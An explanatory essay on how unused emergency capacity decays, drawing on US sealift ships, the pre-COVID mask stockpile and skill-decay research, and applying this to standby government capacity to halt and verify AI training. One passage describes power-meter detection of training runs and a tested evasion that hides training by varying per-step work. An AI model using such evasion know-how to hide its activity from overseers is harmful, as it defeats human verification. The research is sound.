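# How unused emergency capacity wastes away, and what it would cost to keep standby AI enforcement ready

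## What readiness consists of

Standby capacity is the people, equipment, information and powers that a government keeps for a task it is not carrying out now. Examples include reserve cargo ships, warning sirens, stores of medicine, teams of weapons inspectors and laws that take effect only in an emergency. These can go unused for years, and the capacity may waste away in that time even though the inventories and organisation charts stay the same. The problem also applies to a newer proposal that governments prepare to restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI), in case they ever need to, without imposing the restrictions yet.

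The Ready Reserve Force of the United States is a fleet of former commercial ships that the government owns and keeps inactive until the armed forces have to move heavy equipment overseas. Each ship must be ready to sail by a deadline between 4 and 20 days after it is called up. In August 1990 the fleet had 96 ships, and the government called up 78 of them for the Gulf War. Only a quarter met their deadlines, according to *Ready Reserve Force* (1994), a review by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. Some ships had mechanical problems, caused partly by lack of use. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 45 activated ships that had not run since the government acquired them. Some crew members also arrived late or did not know the ship they had joined.

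Official records can miss this sort of decline for a long time. The Defense Department's inspector general found that the Navy's sealift command relied on its contractors' reports of ships' condition and had no procedure for checking them against inspections (*Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting*, 2020). One ship was listed as available for 99 days despite a fault that should have ruled it out. Germany found a similar problem in 2020, when it held its first nationwide warning test in 30 years. The Associated Press (2023) reported that many sirens stayed silent, partly because they had been taken down after the Cold War, and that local authorities knew about the removals.

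### Response time and warning time

Atrophy is the loss of the ability to do a task because nobody is doing it. How much it matters depends on response time and warning time. Response time is the time from the order to act until the task is completed to the required standard. Warning time is the time from when a government recognises the need to act until it is too late to act. A government can still rebuild a lapsed capacity after deciding to use it, which is called reconstitution, but the rebuilding then counts towards the response time.

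The comparison of response time with warning time comes from military thinking. In *Get Real on Military Readiness*, published by War on the Rocks, Admiral John Harvey restates the work of the security scholar Richard Betts and calls a nation ready if it can turn potential capability into actual capability in no more time than it has between the decision to do so and the start of the conflict. Warning time starts before that decision, when the threat is recognized, so it must also cover any days that ministers spend arguing about whether to give the order. If *D* is the time spent deciding, *R* the response time and *W* the warning time, the capacity is adequate only if *D* + *R* is less than *W*.

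A capacity can therefore be adequate without being instantly available. In *Military Readiness*, Betts distinguishes operational readiness, the ability to fight immediately, from structural readiness, the existence of units that need time to prepare in a crisis. The two compete for the same money. For the reserve ships, GAO put the cost at about $800,000 per ship per year before the Gulf War, and about $3 million to keep a ship at high readiness afterwards. Galvin (2023), in *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'*, adds that high readiness also wears out people and equipment, while low readiness risks arriving too late.

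A response time also means little until someone specifies the task. The US must be able to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order, but according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), the achievable time depends on the kind of test and how it is conducted. The specification should also include how long the effort must last. In *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019), the head of the agency that runs the reserve ships told Defense News that he had enough mariners to get the ships to sea, but that the shortage would show four to six months later, when the first crews wanted relief.

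### The slowest chain

A task needs several parts, and each part has its own rate of decay and its own rebuilding time. Some of the work can go on side by side: engineers can start a ship's engines while the rest of the crew is still travelling. Other steps have to wait for an earlier one, as loading has to wait for the cargo to reach the port. To find the response time, take each chain of steps in which every step waits for the one before it, add up the durations, and pick the longest total:

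*R* = the largest value, over all chains, of (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ)

where the *t*'s are the durations of the steps in a chain. If a part has lapsed, rebuilding it is a step like any other, and usually a long one. So one missing part can hold up all the others, however good their condition.

Under the model, a government can also spend a lot on readiness and gain no time. The Maritime Administration, which manages the reserve ships, repaired them after the Gulf War. In 1993 it activated six without prior notice, and all were ready on time or early. This was an easy test, because the six had left war service only seven months earlier, on average, and had received almost $30 million of work. But the Army could not get its tanks and helicopters to the ports fast enough to use ships that were ready in four or five days, because the rail facilities at its bases had deteriorated. At the funding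 levels of the time, some of the repairs would take 15 to 20 years. Martin and Yardley (2019), in *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness*, were still advising that sealift should not have to be readier than the rest of the delivery system. Some slack is useful, since a part with time to spare can slip a little without delaying everything else, but it is harder to justify paying nearly four times as much per ship for it.

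The US Army rates its units in a similar way. Galvin explains that a unit gets separate scores for the number of its people, their training, the amount of its equipment and the condition of that equipment, and that its overall rating is usually the lowest of the four. This prevents having enough vehicles from making up for untrained drivers. The overall rating does not show how long the weakest part would take to fix, and response time depends on that.

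Weaknesses can also add up even when no single part looks terrible. In September 2019 the US military activated 33 of its 61 sealift ships at once. Mercogliano's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus* reports that around 64% of the fleet was fit for tasking, 82% of the ships called up were ready for sea, and 78% succeeded on the mission measure. Multiplied together, these give about 41%, against a target of 85%. A fleet can still sail with the ships that remain, but a task that needs every one of its parts fails if any of them does.

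Rebuilding times are easy to underestimate, partly because they depend on markets and laws that the agency in charge does not control. In 2018 the US Navy planned to extend the working lives of 31 reserve ships, buy an estimated 26 used ones and start building new ones. By February 2025 it had extended the lives of six, bought seven and started building none, according to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). Extensions had become increasingly expensive, Congress had capped purchases of foreign-built ships at ten, no domestic market existed for the type the Navy wanted, and the Navy had cancelled its new design because of cost.

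### Three kinds of loss

People often use "decay" for losses that have different causes and remedies. An emergency may use up a stock that nobody then replaces, which partly explains what happened to pandemic stockpiles before COVID-19. Money fixes this if suppliers can deliver. Atrophy can occur even when nothing has been used up. The reserve ships that had never run, for example, were all still there in 1990. The remedy for atrophy is to use the capacity, or to exercise it in a way that is close enough to real use.

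An ability can also be well maintained and still lose its value because its purpose has changed. Martin and Yardley found sealift crews maintaining equipment to readiness standards based on outdated requirements. Laws can become outdated too. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed in 2024 but was vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) recounts that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Practice in applying the $100 million rule would not have helped. The rule would have needed revising, and a regulator can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

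Economists make much the same division for individual workers. De Grip and Van Loo (2002), in *The economics of skills obsolescence*, list atrophy separately from obsolescence caused by technological and organisational change. In practice the causes mix. Many of the reserve ships run on steam, which commercial shipping has almost entirely abandoned, so marine engineers have fewer places to keep up their steam certificates and are losing the skill through lack of practice.

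### Standby AI enforcement

Standby AI enforcement is public capacity to impose and verify restrictions on AI development, kept ready while those restrictions are not in force. What this would involve depends on how companies make AI models. A model is a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into a response. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for weeks or months, and set those numbers by adjusting them slightly at each step. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a trained model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network.

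The chips sit in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling to run them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts continuously. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size and adds that the true number is probably higher. Many of these data centres have nothing to do with AI, and smelters, paper mills and large hospitals use similar amounts of power, so power use alone does not identify an AI site.

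*Radical Optionality* makes the fullest case for preparing without yet restricting. Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid over-regulation now while building the capacity to regulate competently later, if the need becomes clear. They start from four assumptions: that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain; that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight; and that the capacity to oversee it takes years to build. The last assumption matters most to their argument. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers are all slow, so a government that begins when the danger is unmistakable has probably begun too late, because reconstitution would take longer than the warning period. Their measures include reporting duties for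 companies, protection for whistleblowers, government evaluations of models, and a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom officials could call in an emergency. Given the stakes, they would have governments spend almost without limit on all this, though few treasuries budget that way.

Critics object that a government that keeps enforcement capacity ready will start to see reasons to use it. In a shorter restatement, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise otherwise. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians, and point out that collecting information and hiring staff are not coercive powers. This reply is fair for reporting duties but weaker for the power to shut down a company's computers. Winter and Bullock seem to agree, since they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list for fear of abuse.

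Others want the capacity because they expect to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to halt AI development on demand, and favours an eventual worldwide halt. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy. Both camps think the capacity should exist before anyone needs it, though they disagree about what governments should do with it.

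### The example order

Suppose a government orders the suspension of large AI training runs at several data centres and has to verify that they have stopped. This invented case goes further than anything in *Radical Optionality*, but it is concrete enough to take apart. It needs:

- legal power to order the suspension, enter the sites and demand records, with a workable definition of a "large" run
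- a decision chain, meaning the officials who must agree before the order goes out and before each later step
- trained inspectors, who check the sites, and evaluators, who test what the suspended runs have already produced
- test tools, and secure computing on which evaluators can examine a company's models without leaking them
- records of where the chips and data centres are
- working contacts at the companies, so that the order reaches someone who can stop a run and explain the logs

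Stopping the machines may be the quickest part. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that pausing a single training run is technically simple and that the delay would likely come from getting permission. Proving that training has stopped is harder. Cutting a data centre's power would prove it, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this would harm any other important computing in the same building. If the power stays on, inspectors need a way to tell training from other work.

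One candidate is a fairly simple power meter. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so the site's power draw has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, track that rhythm with a meter that samples at least twice a second. On simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator was not trying to hide them. The most effective evasion they tested, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. Data from a real site may be messier than these simulations. The method also depends on chips working in step, so a change in how companies train models could make it ineffective.

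Meters only help at known sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests finding undeclared ones through suppliers' documents, satellite images and inspections, all of which take time to organise. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres periodically, but warn that tracking gets harder the later it starts. Their assessment covers only the technology, not whether the AI agencies of 2026 have enough inspectors.

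Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose that, with everything in place, it takes one day to serve the order, two for inspectors to reach the sites and fit meters, and five to take measurements and check them against company records, for a response time of eight days. If the inspectors have left, and recruiting and training new ones takes 180 days, the response time becomes 180 + 2 + 5, or 187 days. Officials can serve the order during the 180 days, so faster legal work would not shorten the total. If the meters are also obsolete and take 90 days to replace, the total stays at 187 days as long as they are replaced while the inspectors are being recruited and trained. If the recruits cannot train without the new meters, it rises to 277 days. With a warning time of 60 days, a response that takes 187 or 277 days would be too late even if ministers gave the order immediately.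 An eight-day response would leave them about seven weeks to decide whether to give it.

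## Supplies: pandemic stockpiles before COVID-19

The United States entered the COVID-19 pandemic with about an eighth as many N95 masks as it had bought in 2006 to prepare for a pandemic. This happened even though supplies look like the easiest part of a standby capacity to keep, since they need no training and are easy to store and count. Little of the loss was atrophy in the strict sense. The government handed out most of the masks in an earlier pandemic and bought too few to replace them, and some of the rest passed their expiry dates.

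The masks belonged to the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal store of drugs, vaccines and medical equipment. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set it up in 1999 to prepare for chemical and biological attacks, and its role later grew to include hurricanes and epidemics. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran the stockpile until 2018, when HHS transferred control to its own preparedness office. Much of the disagreement about the numbers comes from confusing N95 respirators, which fit tightly to the face and filter out most airborne particles, with surgical masks, or facemasks, which fit loosely and protect the wearer less.

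### From purchase to shortage

In 2006 the government used one-off money for influenza preparedness to buy 104 million N95s and 52 million facemasks. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, gives these figures and describes the purchase as a start on closing a much larger gap. Its co-authors include Greg Burel, the stockpile's director at the time.

The masks got their first big test in April 2009, when H1N1 influenza reached the United States. GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011) reports that the CDC released a quarter of its influenza supplies on 26 April and that every state had its share a week later. Delivery was quick, but the mask models that arrived were often not the ones hospitals used. This mattered because an N95 only works if it seals against the face, so each wearer has to be fitted for a particular model. Officials in Snohomish County,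 Washington, lacked the equipment to do the fitting. CDC officials told GAO that the need had seemed urgent, so they had bought whatever was available soonest and could not match the models to local hospitals.

Mask manufacturers asked for immediate restocking in mid-2009, and an association of state health officials did the same in 2010, according to a Washington Post story that ran in The Press Democrat as *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. HHS planned to spend $257 million of its leftover pandemic money to replenish the stockpile's influenza supplies, though GAO does not give the share for masks. Officials later said that most of the protective equipment in the stockpile before COVID-19 came from purchases made in response to H1N1. The government therefore did replace some masks, so the common claim that it replaced none is slightly overstated,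 but it bought far fewer than it had handed out and then almost stopped. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) shows that HHS made no commitment above $1 million for protective equipment from fiscal year 2015 to 2019.

In December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s. *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020) reported that by 8 April 2020 it had almost run out of N95s, surgical masks, face shields and gowns. HHS had announced in early March that it would buy 500 million N95s over 18 months, but by then other buyers wanted them too. The CDC also loosened its advice in March to let hospitals short of respirators use facemasks. GAO counted 107 million N95s in the stockpile in October 2020, roughly the number bought in 2006. Rebuilding the stock therefore took about seven months from the announcement, even with emergency money, though the stockpile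 was also sending masks to the states during that time.

### What the published figures count

Officials and journalists have given several figures for how many masks were sent out in 2009 and how many were left in 2020. Most of these figures agree once you count the two kinds of mask separately.

CDC's *The 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (2010) lists two releases: more than 39 million masks and respirators in April, and another 59.5 million N95s that HHS authorised in October. The April figure covers both kinds. A quarter of the whole 2006 purchase is exactly 39 million, which suggests that the first release contained about 26 million N95s and 13 million facemasks. If so:

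26 million + 59.5 million = 85.5 million N95s

85.5 million + 13 million = 98.5 million masks of both kinds

The two best-known figures, 85 million and 100 million, would then describe the same deliveries. The split is an inference, and it fits badly with Patel and colleagues' figure of 75% for the share of N95s deployed, which would be 78 million of the 104 million bought in 2006. HHS may have shipped less than it authorised, or the stockpile may have grown a little since 2006.

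Some of the confusion comes from mislabelling. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* describes the 39 million as N95s and gives that number alongside a figure of 30 million masks left, which makes the loss look far smaller than it was.

| Published figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 39 million sent out | N95s and facemasks in the first release, April 2009 | CDC |
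| 85 million sent out | N95s only, over the whole pandemic | The Press Democrat |
| About 100 million sent out | N95s and facemasks, over the whole pandemic | Patel and colleagues |
| 12 or 13 million left | N95s, from an exact count of 12.6 million in December 2019 | GAO |
| 5 million more left | N95s that HHS classed as expired in March 2020 | The Press Democrat |
| 30 million left | Surgical masks, from an exact count of 30.8 million | GAO |
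| 35 million left | A health official's mistaken figure for N95s, given to a Senate committee | The Press Democrat |

The N95s released in 2009 equal about 82% of the 104 million bought in 2006, and those that officially expired equal about 5%. Later purchases make these shares inexact, but most of the depletion clearly came from distribution.

Not all the masks that left the stockpile were used, though. Nebraska officials told GAO that they had used only a few cases of the federal supplies and were storing the rest, and in June 2010 Vermont was still paying for storage. The federal government had no plan for taking unused items back. So some of the 85 million masks probably expired in state warehouses, even though federal records would count them as used.

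The official count of expired masks may also be too low. Patel and colleagues put the shelf life of most respirators at five years, so masks bought just after H1N1 would have expired around 2015. Yet in 2020 HHS classed only 5 million of its roughly 17 million N95s as expired. Some models may last longer, but few masks were bought after 2014, so much of the stock classed as unexpired was probably old.

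### Why replacement failed

Emergency money had paid for the masks, but the money to replace them had to come mostly from the stockpile's ordinary budget of roughly $600 million a year. Burel told the Center for Public Integrity that this covered only about half of the items experts wanted each year. Much of the budget was also committed in advance. Storage, transport and staff have taken about a third of spending in recent years, and expiring drugs had to be replaced. An anthrax vaccine, for example, lasts four years, and a smallpox pill lasts seven.

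In most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration asked for, so the shortfall began with the administration's request. Officials told GAO that they had to fit the stockpile's needs around the department's other needs and the president's priorities, and that buying everything on the list would cost billions of dollars more per year.

Masks were a low priority in that budget. From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to supplies for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief money. About three quarters of that went to supplies for anthrax and smallpox, while about $6 million, or 0.1%, went to protective equipment.

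There was a reasonable argument for this. Hardly anyone except the US government buys anthrax vaccine, so the manufacturer may stop making it if the government stops buying. HHS spent $1.7 billion over those years on just four products that its experts wanted to keep in production. Hospitals buy masks all the time, and Burel said the stockpile's experts left masks and ventilators off the list for that reason.

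In a pandemic, every hospital buys masks at once. Orders during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic created a backlog of two to three years, according to Patel and colleagues, and a significant share of production was abroad, where governments could block exports. The market was therefore a sensible source of masks in a normal year but a poor one in a pandemic, which was the only event the stockpile was meant for.

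In the process that GAO describes, nothing obliged anyone to reorder a product when its stock fell below a set level. Each year, experts from several agencies compared the stockpile with recommended quantities and scored each product, partly on how critical it was and how easily staff could use it. Their review then guided purchases three years ahead. A shortage therefore led to a recommendation, which had to compete with all the others.

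HHS then began reorganising the expert group after 2017 and completed no reviews for 2017, 2018 or 2019, although the law required them. Officials told GAO that nobody in the preparedness office was responsible for making sure the reviews happened. HHS had produced reviews from 2012 to 2016 without restoring the masks, and the skipped reviews would only have guided purchases from fiscal year 2020, so the lapse cannot explain why the masks were missing. But it is the one clear case of atrophy in this history, because an office stopped carrying out a routine and then struggled to restart it. When the reviews resumed, HHS used a shortened version that relied on the preparedness office's own staff, with little outside expertise, and left out most of what a 2019 law had added.

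### What the stockpile was for

Former managers reply that critics misunderstand what the stockpile is for. In CBS News' *Largest U.S. stockpile of medical supplies is "very stressed," former director says*, Burel calls it a "very last lifeline" for when other supplies run out. Others who ran it say they never expected it to meet the whole country's need for protective equipment for months, according to The Daily Signal's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*. This argument predates the shortage, since Patel and colleagues warned in 2017 that the country could not rely on the stockpile as its only source.

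States kept their own supplies. California had bought 50 million N95s, nearly half as many as the federal government, and in 2009 decided to distribute up to half of them, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009).

The size of the need also supports the managers. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that health workers would need between 1.7 and 3.5 billion N95s in a severe pandemic. The 104 million bought in 2006 would have met 3% to 6% of that need. Even a fully restocked federal reserve would have left a serious shortage in 2020, so accounts that blame the whole shortage on the failure to restock are overstated.

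Still, Patel and colleagues say that stockpiles should cover the first surge of demand while factories increase production. They put normal US production at 1.5 billion N95s a year, or about 4.1 million a day. At that rate, the 2006 purchase equaled about 25 days of production, and the stock in December 2019 equaled three. They also say that American manufacturers have very little ability to increase output immediately, so three days of production is too little even for the modest role that the managers describe.

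Their defence also assumes that the states and hospitals were fully stocked. By around 2014 the masks that hospitals and health departments had bought for H1N1 were expiring, and replacing them could cost many millions of dollars, according to HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'*. Hospitals also kept very little spare stock in normal times, to save money. Those responsible for each stockpile could rely on another as the reserve, and several stockpiles shrank at the same time.

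### Expired masks in Britain, France and Canada

Britain had also stockpiled for influenza, but age was a bigger problem there. When COVID-19 arrived, some of its masks were past their printed expiry dates. Officials had tested some of these and put later dates on the boxes. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported in 2020 that the stockpile also contained no gowns, although advisers had recommended in June 2019 that they be added.

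France's reserve was much larger and shrank faster. A Senate inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state's stock of surgical masks had fallen from about 754 million at the end of 2017 to about 100 million two years later. Tests had shown that many of the old masks no longer met the standard, and health officials ordered far fewer new ones than they wrote off. The state had also left employers such as hospitals to buy their own FFP2 masks, roughly the European equivalent of N95s, and then let its own stock run out.

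In a smaller case, Canada's public health agency closed a warehouse in Regina in 2019 and threw away about two million N95 masks, which it had bought in 2009 and which had expired in 2014. The agency had five years after they expired to order new ones. Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that the agency had known since at least 2010 about problems in how it managed its stockpile.

### The price of a full shelf

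A government can work out in advance what it costs to keep a stock in date:

*C* = *N* × *p* ÷ *L*

Here *C* is the annual replacement cost, *N* the number of units held, *p* the price of one unit and *L* the shelf life in years. The formula follows from a buying pattern that Patel and colleagues recommend. If masks last five years, the stockpile manager buys a fifth of the target each year. The stockpile reaches its target after five years, and from the sixth year each new batch replaces the oldest one.

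Maintaining a stockpile of 100 million masks with a five-year shelf life means buying 20 million a year. At an illustrative price of $1 each, that would cost $20 million a year, or about 3% of a $600 million budget. At 50 cents each it would cost $10 million, and at $3 it would cost $60 million, a tenth of the budget.

The $20 million leaves out storage, transport and staff. If these make up a third of total spending, as they recently have across the whole stockpile, the total becomes $30 million. Masks take up a lot of space for their price, so the true figure may be higher. It would be lower if testing safely extended the shelf life, since masks that last ten years cost half as much to maintain. Selling older masks to hospitals before they expire would also recover some of the money, but officials told GAO that the stockpile had no legal authority to do so.

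A standing order of this kind also replaces masks that have been used. If an emergency had used up every mask at the start of 2010, buying 20 million a year would have refilled the stockpile by the end of 2014 and kept it full, without anyone having to make a special case for restocking. At $1 per mask, ten years of this would have cost $200 million, less than the $257 million that HHS planned to spend on influenza supplies after H1N1. The comparison is rough because that money had other uses too, but it suggests that the cost of masks alone does not explain why the shelves stayed empty for a decade.

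A standing order refills a stockpile slowly, so only 40 million masks would have been available for a second emergency at the end of 2011. Replacing all 85 million at once would close the gap as soon as factories could deliver, but at the same price it would cost $85 million, about a seventh of one year's budget. A stockpile could combine a steady annual order to replace ageing stock with an emergency fund that pays out automatically after a large release.

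The formula works for any equipment that ages in storage, including the power meters in the example order. For meters, *L* should be the time until they wear out or become obsolete, whichever comes first.

### The stockpile after the emergency money

COVID-19 brought another round of one-time funding and a much larger stock to maintain. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s, more than twice its 90-day goal of 300 million, but only 79 million gowns, against a goal of 265 million. It also held about 158,000 ventilators, up from 19,000 before the pandemic. HHS expected a contract to store and maintain them to cost $111 million a year, or about $700 per ventilator.

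Maintaining just the goal of 300 million N95s would take 60 million new masks a year, which would cost $60 million at the same assumed price of $1 each. Adding the ventilator contract brings the total to $171 million, about a fifth of the stockpile's regular 2022 budget of $845 million. The administration itself estimated that the stockpile needed more than twice that budget, $1.8 billion, to maintain what it had that year and take on new products developed with federal support.

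From January 2022 the government drew 400 million N95s from the stockpile to make them widely available to the public. This put the masks to use before they expired and reduced future upkeep costs. With the usual five-year shelf life, any N95s left from the 2020 and 2021 purchases would expire in 2025 and 2026. HHS would then face much the same choice as it did around 2014, but with a bigger stock. One official had told GAO that only two people in the responsible branch were experts in protective equipment, and that looking after such quantities would require more experts.

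The division of labour with the states was also still unsettled. In May 2024, after surveying health officials in all 62 states and other jurisdictions that the stockpile serves, GAO recommended that HHS define the stockpile's roles and communicate them. In a 2026 review, GAO recommended that the CDC and the federal preparedness office collect information on whether these jurisdictions could meet the standards for public health and health care preparedness, and identify the gaps. Without that information, federal planners cannot tell how much the stockpile would have to add to what the states have. Both recommendations were open when GAO published the review, and HHS's response was due that summer.

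## Skills: how fast trained people lose what they do not practise

Trained people get worse at a skill when they stop practising it, which psychologists call skill decay. On average, they lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months without practice. They tend to relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, so a government that expects plenty of warning can let some skills lapse.

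### The average rate of loss

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, provides the largest body of evidence. It pools 1,344 results from 457 earlier reports. All concern procedural skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, tracking a target with a control stick or putting a golf ball.

Some of these studies counted errors and others counted seconds, so comparing them requires a common unit, the effect size. This is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. If trainees average 80 points at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and 75 points months later, they have lost half a standard deviation. Losing a full standard deviation is serious, because it takes an average trainee down to a level that about 84% of the group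 exceeded when training ended.

Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month. Speed fell by 0.06, as did scores that mix speed and accuracy. These rates look small until you compare them with what the training achieved. The dissertation behind the article, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), puts the average gain in accuracy at 1.49 standard deviations. The line that best fits the results also starts with a drop of 0.25, so the expected loss after *t* months is:

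loss of accuracy = 0.25 + 0.08 × *t*

After 6.5 months this comes to 0.77, about half of 1.49. Speed lasts longer, partly because training improves it more. Half of the gain in speed is gone after about 13 months, and half of the gain in mixed scores is gone after about 11 months.

These averages are a poor guide to any single task. The length of the gap accounted for only about 14% of the real variation between results on accuracy. People retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones and complex tasks better than simple ones, but the real-world tasks were also more complex, so Tatel could not tell which feature mattered. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, the novices kept 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, compared with the 52% and 20% that the averages would predict, although the 68% figure is very uncertain. *Evidence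 for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review of rules on returning to practice, cites the opposite case, where trainee orthopaedic surgeons completely lost their simulated shoulder-surgery skills after six months without using them. *Surgery and technical skill decay* looked for a typical time before surgical skills fade and found none.

The straight line is also doubtful over long periods, because few researchers waited long enough to test it. Of the 493 gaps between training and retest in Tatel's main data, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. If the line held, the whole gain in accuracy would disappear in under 16 months. *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* cites a study in which medical students who had learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation did better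 than that. They averaged 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 months and 61% after 42 months, so the decline had almost stopped.

On the other hand, many studies probably understate the early loss, because people relearn during the test. If someone misses the first putt badly and sinks the next nine, their average will still look good. In 122 of the results Tatel collected, people did better after a gap of more than a week than they had at the end of training, which is hard to explain by disuse. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes a retest of 150 people after a month, which showed that the choice of measurement can bias estimates of decay, especially when the measurement includes relearning.

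### How often to practise

An agency can turn these figures into a practice schedule by deciding how much loss it will accept:

*t* = (*q* × *G* − *d*) ÷ *m*

Here *t* is the number of months between sessions, *G* the gain from training, *q* the largest share of that gain staff may lose, *d* the drop at the start and *m* the monthly loss. If staff may lose no more than a quarter of their gain in accuracy, the limit is 0.25 × 1.49, or 0.37 standard deviations. The initial drop accounts for 0.25 standard deviations, leaving 0.12. At a loss of 0.08 a month, that lasts about a month and a half, so staff need to practise every six to seven weeks.

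| Type of score | Gain from training | Drop at the start | Loss per month | A quarter of the gain lost after | Half lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 6 to 7 weeks | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 5 to 6 months | 13 months |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 | under 3 weeks | 11 months |

The practice interval depends heavily on the initial drop, which may reflect a real loss in the first days or just people's need to warm up on their first attempt. Without the initial drop, the interval for accuracy lengthens to 4.7 months. Practising every three months falls between the two intervals and is easier to schedule, but under the full formula, staff will have lost about a third of their gain just before each session.

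The calculation assumes that the skill fades at the average rate, that staff never use it between sessions, and that each session restores it completely. It also assumes that skills fade as quickly after a refresher as after the original course, which is probably too pessimistic. People who had occasional chances to perform the task, even just an earlier retest, lost 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy per month, though Tatel found no clear benefit for speed.

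Better initial training may also allow longer intervals. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of research, mostly from the military and aviation. In that research, the level people reached in training was repeatedly the best predictor of how well they performed later. In one study of simulated space missions, the group that had practised 60 times lost twice as much as the group that had practised 120 times.

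A quarter of the gain is an arbitrary limit. An agency needs to know whether its staff can still do the job to the required standard, and an average can hide widespread failure. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. Asking staff to rate their own skills is unlikely to help much. Gawron describes a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots in which performance worsened with the years since certification but was unrelated to the pilots' ratings of their own skill. Managers would learn more from a short practical test, which would also give staff some practice.

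### Individuals and teams

Inspectors would work in teams, and there is much less research on how teams lose skills than on how individuals do. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) found only three papers on teams from 2012 to mid-2024, against 67 on individuals. They also ran an experiment with 81 students in 27 teams. The students trained for five hours over two days on a computer simulation of an oil-rig explosion, earning points for rescuing survivors and shutting off valves. They played some rounds alone, controlling all the rig workers, helicopters and boats, and others in teams of three, with one role each. After an average of 73 days without practice, they came back for a two-hour session.

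Students who played alone had averaged 141 points at the end of training. They scored 86 in their first round back and 162 in their third. Teams went from 279 to 211 and then to 299. Everyone had started near zero, so individuals had lost about 40% of their gain and teams about 25%. The 2025 meta-analysis would predict a loss of about 30% after a gap of that length. Both individuals and teams passed their old level within the session, and they did not differ significantly in how fast they relearned.

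The order of the rounds strongly affected team scores. Teams that started with a team round scored 93 points below their previous level, while those whose members had first played a round alone scored only 35 below. Individual scores fell by about 54 points in either order. Arthur and colleagues think playing alone helped because each student had to perform all three roles, and so relearned their teammates' jobs as well as their own. They had not set out to test this, and the teams were groups of undergraduates who did not otherwise work together, so the result needs repeating. It would be easy to apply, though, since each inspector could run through the whole procedure alone before the team reassembles.

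Practising individually may not restore a team's coordination. In earlier experiments by Cooke and colleagues, described in the same paper, three-person crews controlling a simulated drone lost some of their ability to coordinate within ten weeks, but soon recovered it. The loss depended more on how the members interacted than on how competent each member was.

### Inspectors and evaluators

The 2025 meta-analysis covers tasks like fitting a power meter, which inspectors would do under the example order. It does not cover tasks like judging whether a pattern of power use shows training or other computing, spotting a gap in a company's logs, or testing what a model can do. The monthly rates therefore apply to only part of an inspector's job and to little of an evaluator's.

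The evidence on mental tasks is mixed. Until recently the standard reference was a 1998 meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 articles, led by Winfred Arthur, who later ran the team experiment. According to Tatel, it found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, though the second figure comes from three data points. Cognitive tasks lost 1.15 standard deviations on average and physical tasks 0.75. Losses after one to seven days averaged about 1.0. Tatel applied the same method to studies from the same period, but only to skills with a physical component, and found a loss of accuracy of just 0.13 within a week.

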